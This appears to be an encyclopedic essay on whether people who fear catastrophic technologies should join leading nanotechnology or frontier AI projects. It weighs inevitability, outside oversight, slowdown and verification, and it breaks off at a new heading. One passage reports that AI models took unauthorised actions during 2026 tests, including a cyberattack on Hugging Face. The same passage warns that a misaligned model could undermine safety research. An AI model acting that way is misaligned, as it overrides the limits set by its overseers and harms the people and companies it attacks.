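# Joining a dangerous technology project to make it safer: the argument for influence over abstention in nanotechnology and AI

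## The choice and the argument for taking part

Some people who think a new technology could cause a catastrophe still help to build it, because they expect others to build it anyway and want careful people among the builders. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, gave an early version of this reasoning in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He argued that nobody could stop nanotechnology or artificial intelligence (AI), so the task was to guide whoever led their development. Founders and employees of AI companies have since defended their work in much the same way. Others with the same fears refuse or leave such work because they think careful builders mostly hasten the danger.

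A safety-minded person, meaning someone who thinks the technology could cause a catastrophe and puts preventing that first, must choose whether to take part when they have the chance to join, fund or start a leading project. A leading project is one of the organisations most likely to build the technology first.

### Ways to take part and ways to stay out

Founding a project gives the most control at the start. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the blogger Dubach, half of their thesis is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-focused companies are at the front. Funders can attach conditions to their money. Board members may have the power to dismiss a chief executive, while advisers can only try to persuade the leadership.

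Most people who face this choice are deciding whether to accept a job offer, and the jobs differ greatly. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a careers guide revised in 2024, the charity 80,000 Hours (2023) identifies some roles aimed directly at preventing catastrophe, including research on making AI systems safe, writing the rules under which a company releases a system, and protecting its systems from theft. The great majority of jobs, from training larger models to sales and fundraising, mainly make the company more successful and speed up the technology's arrival.

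A person who declines to join can do something else, oppose the project by warning the public or campaigning for a halt, or work on outside oversight, which means checks by people whom the project does not employ or control. Joe Benton chose outside oversight in 2026, when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). In October 2026 some 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. People who stay inside can also protest, as more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies did in July 2026 when they signed a letter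 calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules exactly. In this debate, "nanotechnology" means Drexler's proposal, though the word now usually refers to more ordinary kinds of very small materials and devices. He described its mature form in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), the notes of an interview in which Amodei, then a scientific adviser to that funder, took part. A "nanofactory", the size of a desktop machine or larger, would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. Tiny mechanisms would move the molecules at about ten centimetres a second and press them together to react. With parts one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart, each device could perform about 100 million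 reactions a second. Larger machines would join the pieces into finished objects according to a data file, as a 3D printer does. A nanofactory could also make the parts of another nanofactory.

GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) lists some of the capabilities Drexler projected in his technical book *Nanosystems*. A system could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and a set of production systems could double itself in the same time.

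Two fears followed from machines that copy themselves so quickly. One was of runaway replicators, or "grey goo", tiny machines that outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources to make more of themselves. Drexler told GiveWell that this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design such machines deliberately, and he thought other dangers were more likely and closer at hand. The other fear was that one country would suddenly gain a military advantage. A country with factories that make factories could design, test and mass-produce weapons far faster than its rivals. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future*, tells a story in which Japan, Europe and the United States, none of them especially hostile, drift from commercial secrecy into a secret arms race. Their strategists find more and more ways for a superior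 power to strike first safely, and no defence that would be ready in time. The preceding chapter, *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, answers "a clear yes" to whether well-meaning people could use the technology safely, and "an apprehensive maybe" to whether the world could keep the peace. The fear of sudden military advantage made Drexler care so much about the leading force, his name for whichever power gets to advanced nanotechnology first.

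No one has built a nanofactory. In 2015 GiveWell found no scientific consensus that one was possible even in principle, and no focused research effort to make one. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) still places the field in its early stages. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reported a new method for positioning carbon atoms but called Drexler's vision "far from reality" forty years on. So the choice of whether to take part now arises almost entirely in AI.

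### Frontier AI companies

A frontier AI company trains the most capable AI models of its time, the trained programs behind chatbots and software agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the prospectus that Anthropic published for investors in October 2026 to describe what such a company has become. The company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its core plan was to have AI do the research that produces better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

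Who controls the company matters to anyone considering a seat on one of its governing bodies. Anthropic's legal purpose, as published by Willison (2026), is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a formal role in the company's governance, but by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Staff at these companies speak of catastrophe because they are trying to build systems more capable than any human and do not know how to make them reliably do what people want. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue its makers' intended aims. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that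 can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both were responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

Such percentages are personal judgements, and no one has a method for measuring the risk. Researchers outside Anthropic give them too. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something as bad. The worry became less abstract in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the outside world during tests, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that its models write a growing share of its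 code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### The argument in five premises

Anthropic has described its position as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The forum commenter kouteiheika quotes the passage to mock it.

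1. Someone will build the technology whatever any one person, company or country does. This is the inevitability premise.
2. Developers differ in how safely they would build it.
3. If careful people stay away, developers will build it without oversight.
4. A careful person can change which project leads, or how it behaves.
5. The benefit of that change outweighs what the person's help adds to the danger.

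Therefore the careful person should take part.

Some invented figures show how the conclusion depends on every premise. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless project leads and 12% if a careful one does, and that the two are equally likely to lead. Suppose also that a talented recruit raises the careful project's chance of leading from 50% to 51%. The whole benefit of joining is then a reduction in the risk to the world of 0.08 percentage points, one hundredth of the eight-point gap between the projects.

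Joining has no benefit if developers do not differ in risk, or if the recruit cannot change who leads or how the project behaves. If outside regulators would hold even the careless project to a risk of 13%, the gap shrinks to one point and the benefit to 0.01. If the recruit's work also speeds up the whole field and so adds 0.1 points of risk whoever leads, joining does net harm. The inevitability premise matters because, without it, refusing could reduce the risk as much as joining. The average risk in the example is 16%, so a person with one chance in 200 of stopping the technology altogether, by refusing and campaigning, would reduce the risk by 0.08 points, the same as by joining.

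The same comparison fits in one line. Joining lowers the risk only if

q × (R − r) > h + s × A

where q is the amount by which the person raises the careful project's chance of leading, R and r are the risks under the careless and the careful project, h is the danger that the person's help adds, s is the chance that refusing would stop the technology, and A is the average risk. A person who improves a project's conduct, and leaves its chance of leading as it was, lowers R or r directly, and the same costs count against that gain. The sum leaves out the good that the technology might do.

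Someone who says that refusing the job would change nothing, because another person would take it, has to explain why accepting it would change anything. The usual answer is that competition determines whether the technology arrives, but not how. That is coherent, but the case for joining then depends on what this person would do differently from the next candidate, who may also be careful.

Someone can accept all five premises and still refuse to join. The argument compares only joining and staying away, but a job at a regulator or an outside evaluator might do more good than either. The argument is also based only on consequences, whereas 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if it would get done anyway.

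### Which premise each opponent denies

Opponents of taking part often agree with the insiders about the size of the danger. Hubinger stays at Anthropic with a high estimate of the risk of extinction. Benton, whom he used to manage, also took that estimate seriously but left the company. The two sides disagree about the premises of the argument for taking part.

Coxon disputes the claim that AI is inevitable. He asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down "because ‘it's happening anyway’" or call for different conditions. Benton likewise calls AI a technology "that we are choosing to build". The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, rejected inevitability in nanotechnology for a different reason. He thought the kind of machines he took Drexler to be proposing could not work, which would mean that nobody could build them, even in a race.

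Bengio denies that developers differ enough to matter. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he rejects the claim that the United States must develop the technology before China, and each American company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He writes that no company and neither country is prepared to build AI safely. On this view, a careful person who helps the "better" company win achieves very little. Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he doubts that they can do enough with them, since safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to shipping the next model.

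Advocates of outside oversight argue that a project can be checked even without careful insiders. Benton wants companies to report dangerous incidents and submit to independent assessment. He concedes that nobody outside the companies can currently see the frontier, so the third premise describes 2026 fairly well, even if governments could make it false. Many people inside the companies also want outside rules. Amodei has written that the transparency laws and chip export controls that Anthropic and others campaigned for "are not enough".

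80,000 Hours focuses most on the balance of benefit and harm. It thinks most jobs at a frontier AI company mainly bring the dangerous technology closer and leave everyone less time to prepare, and it advises against taking them unless someone has great trust in the company's leadership. Safety work can also speed up the technology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made them more useful and so arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research lowers the risk on balance, so it accepts the fifth premise for some jobs while rejecting it for most.

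### Three different claims

People who defend taking part tend to conflate three claims: that some careful people should be inside leading projects, that a particular person should join a particular project, and that someone should start a new careful project. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to another.

The claim that some careful people should be inside requires the least. A few researchers and security staff could satisfy it, and it can hold even for a reckless company. 80,000 Hours, for instance, guesses that protecting powerful models from theft does good however irresponsible the company is, but says this is very much not true of working in its communications department.

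Whether someone should accept an offer depends on the job, the company and the person's character. 80,000 Hours looks for people who understand the risks well, resist social pressure and can afford to resign. High pay makes it harder to resign, and colleagues who believe in the company can wear down a newcomer's doubts. A safety researcher may do well to accept an offer that someone more easily swayed should refuse.

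Starting a new project is much harder to justify than joining an existing one, because the founders add a competitor to the race. To set an example for the industry or study the most advanced systems, they have to stay near the front, which means raising money to build the systems they fear. A security engineer can be useful at an existing company, but that does not show that starting a new project is worthwhile.

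Founders can, however, try to build something other than another frontier company. Bengio rejects the case for joining the existing companies but accepts a version of the case for starting a careful project. He urges staff to leave the companies and help organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. LawZero has no shareholders, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work.

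## Whether the technology can be stopped

Drexler addressed the inevitability premise in chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*. He considered four ways to stop research on nanotechnology and AI, each more drastic than the last, and gave a reason why each would fail.

The mildest way to try to stop the technology is personal restraint, in which researchers who see the danger decline to do the work. Drexler thought this would barely slow the field. Chemists, biologists and computer engineers were approaching the technology in small steps. Each step brought its own rewards, such as better medicines or faster machines, so people would keep taking them even if they never thought about nanofactories.

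Under local suppression, protesters or voters persuade a city or country to forbid the research, but the work continues elsewhere. Drexler thought a democracy that stopped alone would only hand the lead to a rival, and he cared most about who the leading force would be.

A worldwide ban would meet that objection if every country kept to it, but no country could safely do so without knowing that the others did. Drexler gave two reasons why compliance would be harder to check than with nuclear weapons. First, a treaty can forbid nuclear test explosions, which are unlike anything else, but molecular manufacturing would develop through ordinary chemistry and biology, with no obvious point at which to ban further experiments. Second, making a bomb takes uranium or plutonium from big industrial plants, while a decisive advance in molecular machinery could come from a small laboratory that looks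 like thousands of others.

The remaining option is for one power to try to impose a halt on everyone else by force, but it would have to overcome opponents with nuclear weapons and then police the world's laboratories indefinitely.

Drexler still wanted to delay the dangerous uses of the technology while speeding up the defences against them. His case against stopping is strong if "stopping" means a complete and permanent halt. He judges each method separately and counts it as a failure if anyone continues. By that standard, a mixture of scruples, local laws and partial treaties would fail even if it delayed the field by twenty years.

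### Relinquishment and its critics

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, shared many of Drexler's fears but came to the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called for relinquishment, or giving up a line of research because its results are too dangerous. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large facilities. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would protect the living world like an immune system. Joy thought such a shield might attack the living world itself, and he saw no realistic alternative to limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

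Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. According to Joy, the Americans saw that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy once created, so their own research would end up arming terrorists and hostile states. By this reasoning, a country can make itself safer by stopping alone, a possibility that Drexler's account of local suppression leaves out.

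The precedent is seriously flawed because the Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme into the early 1990s. Joy wanted inspections. He called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", though he granted both of Drexler's points about why it would be hard. Nuclear work had divided fairly cleanly into civilian and military uses, and test explosions left measurable radioactivity. The new technologies would be commercial from the start, so inspectors would need access to company secrets on a scale that no treaty had attempted. Joy also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues who broke it.

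The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had set off Joy's worries, answered within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He maintained that the developments were inevitable and favored ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Joy had written that the world was heading into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written together on the social side of information technology, replied in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) that he had missed the brakes because he looked only at the technology. Courts, regulators, consumers and protest movements also shape what gets built. In 1940 a physicist promised household nuclear power, and as late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

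Their main example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents thought it was unstoppable. Then Europe imposed legal and regulatory obstacles, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and the agricultural company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. One firm had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize that was later found where it was not permitted, and the firm faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. A supporter of the industry told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead.

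Opposition kept genetically modified crops out of much of Europe and slowed them elsewhere, but it did not stop them, and most of the world's soya is now genetically modified. Brown and Duguid doubted that machines would master conversation or common sense for a long time, and progress in AI has since undermined that part of their case for calm. Their broader point, which does not depend on that prediction, was that Joy relied too heavily on the consciences of individual scientists, and that a new kind of danger called for new kinds of institution.

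In *The Big Down* (2003), the campaign group ETC Group asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, the very small particles that manufacturers were already putting into cosmetics and coatings. It went further on molecular manufacturing, which it wrote "must not proceed", even in the laboratory, until society had understood and assessed it. It also proposed an international convention for evaluating new technologies, and listed among its principles that the introduction of a new technology "is not inevitable". When ETC Group announced the report, its director, Pat Mooney, complained of an "almost-total political and regulatory vacuum".

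Critics responded to a broader demand than the group had made. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) argued against halting all research and development, and *The Smaller the Better*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, described a "comprehensive global moratorium" on developing nanotechnology. Governments kept funding the field and never adopted the moratorium.

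### The technological completion conjecture

The most careful statement of inevitability is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, the world will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

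The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as building objects atom by atom, rather than particular machines. If researchers neglect one route to a capability, they may reach it by another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort. The conjecture applies only if research continues, so a collapse of civilisation or a permanent end to research would not disprove it.

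Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. Successful relinquishment would be an example of the second.

Even if the conjecture is true, a capability could arrive in five years or five hundred. The conjecture also does not determine who will develop it first, or which of two technologies will come first. Bostrom adds that the outcome may depend on that order, and on the laws and institutions in place when a technology arrives. Once a capability exists, it may still go unused. Drexler's selective delay is consistent with the conjecture because it changes the order in which technologies arrive without changing which ones are eventually developed.

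### For ever, or for ten years

"It cannot be stopped" can mean that someone will build the technology sooner or later. It can also mean that nobody can delay it by, say, ten years. The completion conjecture supports only the first, weaker claim.

The argument for taking part has to assume that refusal and opposition cannot delay the technology by much, as well as that someone will eventually build it. A safety-minded person who could help delay it by ten years has a reason to do that instead of joining, even if someone is certain to build it in the end. People could use the time to work out how to make it safe, and careful builders could still join later.

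In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, describes a habit of reasoning in which "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She thinks a delay of even a couple of years could be worth a lot, because safety research would continue, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic.

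In the invented figures used earlier for the five premises, the average risk of catastrophe was 16%, and a talented recruit reduced it by 0.08 percentage points by joining the careful project. If ten more years of preparation would lower the risk to 12% at an even rate, each year of delay would reduce it by 0.4 points, and the recruit's contribution would equal about ten weeks of delay. Hardly anyone could delay a whole industry by ten weeks by turning down a job. But few recruits could raise a company's chance of leading by a full percentage point, as the example assumes, and refusing compares better if it is part of a campaign that changes the law.

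Delay might also do less good than these figures assume. Grace lists several reasons why it could be safer to go fast now. Safety research may work best on systems close to the dangerous ones, which would make an early pause a waste. Steady progress may leave fewer chances for one developer to leap ahead of everyone else. If money for computing power builds up during a pause, development might then go faster than before. She thinks each of these could go either way, and nobody has settled them. They are reasons to doubt that delay is useful, and they don't support the claim that it is impossible.

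### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts has looked for evidence against inevitability in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has deployed it at scale. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment.

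Grace has a longer list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to splice DNA between organisms agreed to pause some of their own experiments. They met at Asilomar in California and drew up rules that continued to prohibit certain kinds of experiment. Very few scientists anywhere have tried to clone humans or to alter the genes of human embryos that will be born. When a researcher in China edited the genes of babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

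Drexler's objection to local suppression implies that a ban on human genetic enhancement in one country should have sent the work to another, since a country that enhanced its citizens' genes might gain an advantage over its rivals. Instead, countries with quite different cultures adopted similar restrictions, as far as Grace knows without any explicit agreement. She compares this to other behaviour that people coordinate without a treaty, through shared interests or fear of disapproval.

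*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests another reason why work does not simply move abroad. Innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and a prospect of profit, and countries that flout international norms tend to lack some of these. Copying is much easier, since the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. The paper concludes that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. If so, the best time to stop a dangerous technology is before anyone has built it. The argument is weaker for AI, because China has the researchers, money and market to innovate on its own.

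Useful inventions can also go undeveloped for years when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop a drug from it until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

Her examples show that people can slow a valuable technology by decades, but in most of them the technology was not stopped completely. The biologists who met at Asilomar soon resumed most of their work, and it grew into an industry. Many of the technologies on the list also gave no country power over another. Nuclear weapons did, and countries were slow to restrain them. The United States submitted a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted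 it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Later agreements slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and only nine countries have them today, although many more could have built them.

AI is harder to hold back than strep A vaccines or cloning because it has military promise, like nuclear weapons, and commercial value, like medicine. But countries that built nuclear bombs expected to survive testing them. Grace points out that if advanced AI would probably kill its makers too, a well-informed and selfish government has no reason to build it. Good information could then largely bring about agreement, with little need for a treaty. That holds only to the extent that governments and companies believe in the danger, and many of those now building AI think the risk is small or that they can manage it.

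A count of well-known cases may also understate how often people have held back from developing a technology. A technology that nobody built leaves few records, and people can later take its absence as proof that it would never have worked. In 2022, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas wrote on the legal forum Verfassungsblog about promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though they were considered inevitable at the time.

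### Molecular manufacturing after forty years

Drexler's own technology is an awkward case for the premise that such technologies are inevitable. The nanofactory remains unbuilt after forty years, even though no government banned it and no campaign of refusal drove researchers out of the field.

One possible explanation for the lack of nanofactories is that Smalley was right and the machines cannot work as Drexler described them. The completion conjecture would still hold, because it covers only possible technologies. Another is that the machines are possible but the early steps did not pay. Drexler had expected each advance to bring rewards that would draw researchers to the next. Instead, the money went to nanomaterials and better chips, which could be sold at once and did not lead towards a nanofactory. A third is that the technology will be built once better tools make it easy, as the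 conjecture would predict, and AI may be one of those tools.

On any of these explanations, someone who gave up a career in 1986 to make sure that careful people developed molecular manufacturing first would have been preparing for a race that has still not begun. The technology needed a great deal of deliberate work that nobody was willing to fund. Whether a technology is inevitable therefore depends partly on whether its intermediate products sell. AI differs sharply from nanotechnology in this respect, because each generation of models has attracted the money to train the next.

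### Whether anyone could check a halt in AI

Drexler's two reasons for thinking that nobody could verify a ban apply to AI to different degrees. His point about inspection has become much weaker. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the cutting-edge chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, find large data centres in satellite images and check how much power they drew. Grace lists limiting the supply of computing power as one way to slow AI, either through controls on production and trade or through the choices of the firms that sell it.

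Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing just by seeing it, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for paying customers. They would need records from inside the building or some means of monitoring the chips themselves, which would raise the conflict with trade secrets that Joy foresaw. Inspecting data centres is still far easier than telling one small chemistry laboratory from thousands of others.

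Drexler's point about the stopping line holds up better. Nobody can name the experiment at which an ordinary language model turns into a dangerous system. A government could draw an artificial line by capping the amount of computation used to train a single model. That cap would be measurable, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable models every year, and a cap lowered to compensate would eventually restrict what people could train on ordinary computers.

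The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, uses this to argue that nobody can simply decide not to build advanced AI, because chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so ever weaker groups will be able to build it. He writes that if all the powerful developers refrained together, they would only put off the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely. Even this view, one of the most pessimistic in the field, allows for some delay, and its length depends on how fast the methods improve and how tightly governments control the chips.

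A limit on training would also do nothing about existing models. A finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less hardware than it took to train. A halt would therefore achieve less if it began after stronger models were already in circulation.

### The attempts of 2026

In 2026 some heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, although their companies disagreed about how to pace the work. By doing so, they gave up part of the claim that the technology is inevitable. They can still argue that no company can slow down alone, but that is a reason to seek rules for everyone, and it gives a safety-minded person as much reason to work on those rules as to join a company. The calls are not binding, though, and so far they are weak evidence that a slowdown will happen.

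The UN Security Council also held a session on AI that year. It is the one international body whose decisions can bind every member state, so a worldwide limit could in principle come from there. But any of its five permanent members can veto a binding resolution, and two of them are the United States and China, whose companies lead the field. Those two countries would therefore have to agree first, and would then need the Council mainly to bring in everyone else.

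The most far-reaching proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

The list of precursor traits is an attempt to solve Drexler's problem of where to draw the stopping line. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late, so the bill has to forbid something earlier, but the earlier the line, the more existing products it bans. The magazine Reason raised this objection in November 2026, in an article headed "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". That same month Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority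 for the next Congress. This ban would conflict with the core of Anthropic's published plan. Its line is also blurred, because AI models already do part of the research on their successors.

A national law would also face the objection to local suppression, that Chinese developers would continue their work. How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. An American ban could not stop AI permanently, but it could slow the field considerably, because several of the leading companies are American and rivals learn from their results. It could also give the United States something to offer in return for Chinese limits. Grace argues that if American leaders would accept limits but hold back for fear of China, China is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown.

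### How belief in inevitability can help make itself true

Whether others build a technology depends partly on whether they expect it to be built. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but "the fact that influential people believe that it ...".

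In AI, researchers who think the technology is coming regardless take jobs that bring it closer. Donors and campaigners who share that view put their effort into safer designs rather than the politics of slowing down, so no strong movement for a slowdown forms. That absence then looks like evidence that a slowdown was never possible. Grace found that people around her who worried about AI had for years treated slowing it down as hopeless without much analysis, while willingly attempting technical problems that looked at least as hard.

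A game that Grace describes shows the effect between rivals. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful technology. Each player who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both players lose ten units. If they survive and only one of them has built, that player takes ten units from the other. The average results for the first player are as follows.

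| | The other player builds | The other player does not build |
|---|---|---|
| First player builds | −6 | −1 |
| First player does not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, a player loses six units by building and ten by holding back. If the rival holds back, a player loses one unit by building and nothing by holding back. Both players prefer the outcome in which neither builds, and once they reach it, neither has a reason to change course. But if each is convinced that the other will build, both will build, which confirms what each believed.

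Building can be the better choice even when the first player is unsure whether the rival will build. If the first player thinks the rival will build with probability b, building gives −1 − 5b on average and holding back gives −10b, so building is better whenever b is above 0.2.

With these payoffs, the best choice depends on the chance of destruction. A player should build regardless of what the other does if that chance is below 45%, and should never build if it is above 90%. Between those figures, the choice depends on what each player expects the other to do. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and real governments and companies do not agree on the odds. In this game, a player who puts the chance of destruction at 5% is in an ordinary arms race, and no amount of trust in the rival would change that player's choice, though evidence of danger might.

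Brown and Duguid observe that people who warn of a disaster sometimes prevent it, because society takes notice and acts. They hoped that Joy would be proved wrong in this way. But one side cannot escape the trap in the game just by ceasing to believe in inevitability. At a 50% risk, holding back is the better choice only if a player is more than 80% sure that the other will hold back too. Promises are unlikely to make rival powers that sure, so a halt between them would depend on being able to count each other's computer chips.

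## Choosing the least bad developer

If someone will build a dangerous technology regardless of what others do, it matters who builds it first. Drexler's strategy in *Engines of Creation* started from this point. He expected some power, "whether trustworthy or not", to become the leading force by being first to develop assemblers, his word for machines that build things molecule by molecule and can build copies of themselves. Because assemblers would matter so much in war, he assumed a government or group of governments would control the leading force. He thought people who feared the technology should try to ensure that this force was in a position to be careful.

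### What Drexler wanted the leading force to do

Drexler thought the leader would first have to get through a dangerous period. A destructive machine that copies itself is far simpler to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The leader could therefore cause a disaster before it could prevent one, and so could anyone who stole its work or caught up with it.

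The leader would first contain its replicators, keeping them behind several walls or in laboratories in space. It would also design them to be harmless if they escaped. A replicator could carry a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of copies, or it could need an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Drexler considered accidents a fairly easy problem. He worried more about theft, because the leader would face intelligent opponents.

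The leader would give the world most of the benefits in a safe form, to weaken the motive for theft. Drexler proposed "limited assemblers", which would make only the products they were programmed to make, such as houses or computers, and which users could not reprogram. Scientists and engineers would need more freedom, so he added sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, each with millions of assemblers working in a space no wider than a human hair. A user could build and test anything inside, even a dangerous replicator, but only information could come out, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge that destroyed the contents. If a design passed a public safety review, limited assemblers could then make it outside.

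The leader could also destroy the records of how it had made the first crude assemblers, so that others would have to work out their own method. Drexler thought such measures would only delay rivals, and that stopping them for ever would require policing "on a totalitarian scale".

The leader was to spend that time building active shields, the automatic defences that Joy later criticised. Engineers and hobbyists would test new shields against new threats inside the sealed laboratories, then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler thought automated design systems might do a million years of human engineering in a single year.

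Drexler later tried to calm one of the fears behind this plan. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on safe manufacturing. Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to an "overactive fear of grey goo". If runaway machines are a smaller danger, the case for a careful leader depends more on the risks of theft and deliberate use in war.

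### Why he favoured cooperating democracies

The plan gives the leader enormous power. Drexler expected the leading force to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage", and thought that if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt, it would probably use that advantage to stop opponents from catching up.

He considered and rejected several arrangements. A secret, all-out effort by the democracies would involve too many people for too long to stay secret, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. A balance of power had kept some measure of peace for four decades, but only because a country could fall several years behind and remain safe. With replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union might keep the two sides equal, but he compared them to two gunmen with weapons drawn, either of whom could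 win by shooting first.

That left the cooperating democracies, which already led the world in software and biotechnology. Their governments had long been able to destroy continents and imprison their own citizens, but people could tolerate this because those governments were "fairly tame and stable". He thought democracies suffered more from sloth and incompetence than from evil, and that erratic people could still form competent institutions. The institutions in charge of the technology would need checks and balances, and should be as open as their mission allowed, partly to reassure the Soviet Union. They would also need a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who feared losing the race might panic.

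Drexler asks his readers to pretend that "we (the good guys, attempting to be wise)" make policy for the leading force. His plan therefore says much more about what a careful leader should do than about how to get one. The plan also requires a very long lead. If a lag of one day could be fatal, a leader with a rival a few weeks behind has no time to test shields patiently. Openness makes the lead harder to keep, since information that reassures a rival about the leader's work may also help the rival copy it.

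### A single administration for the whole world

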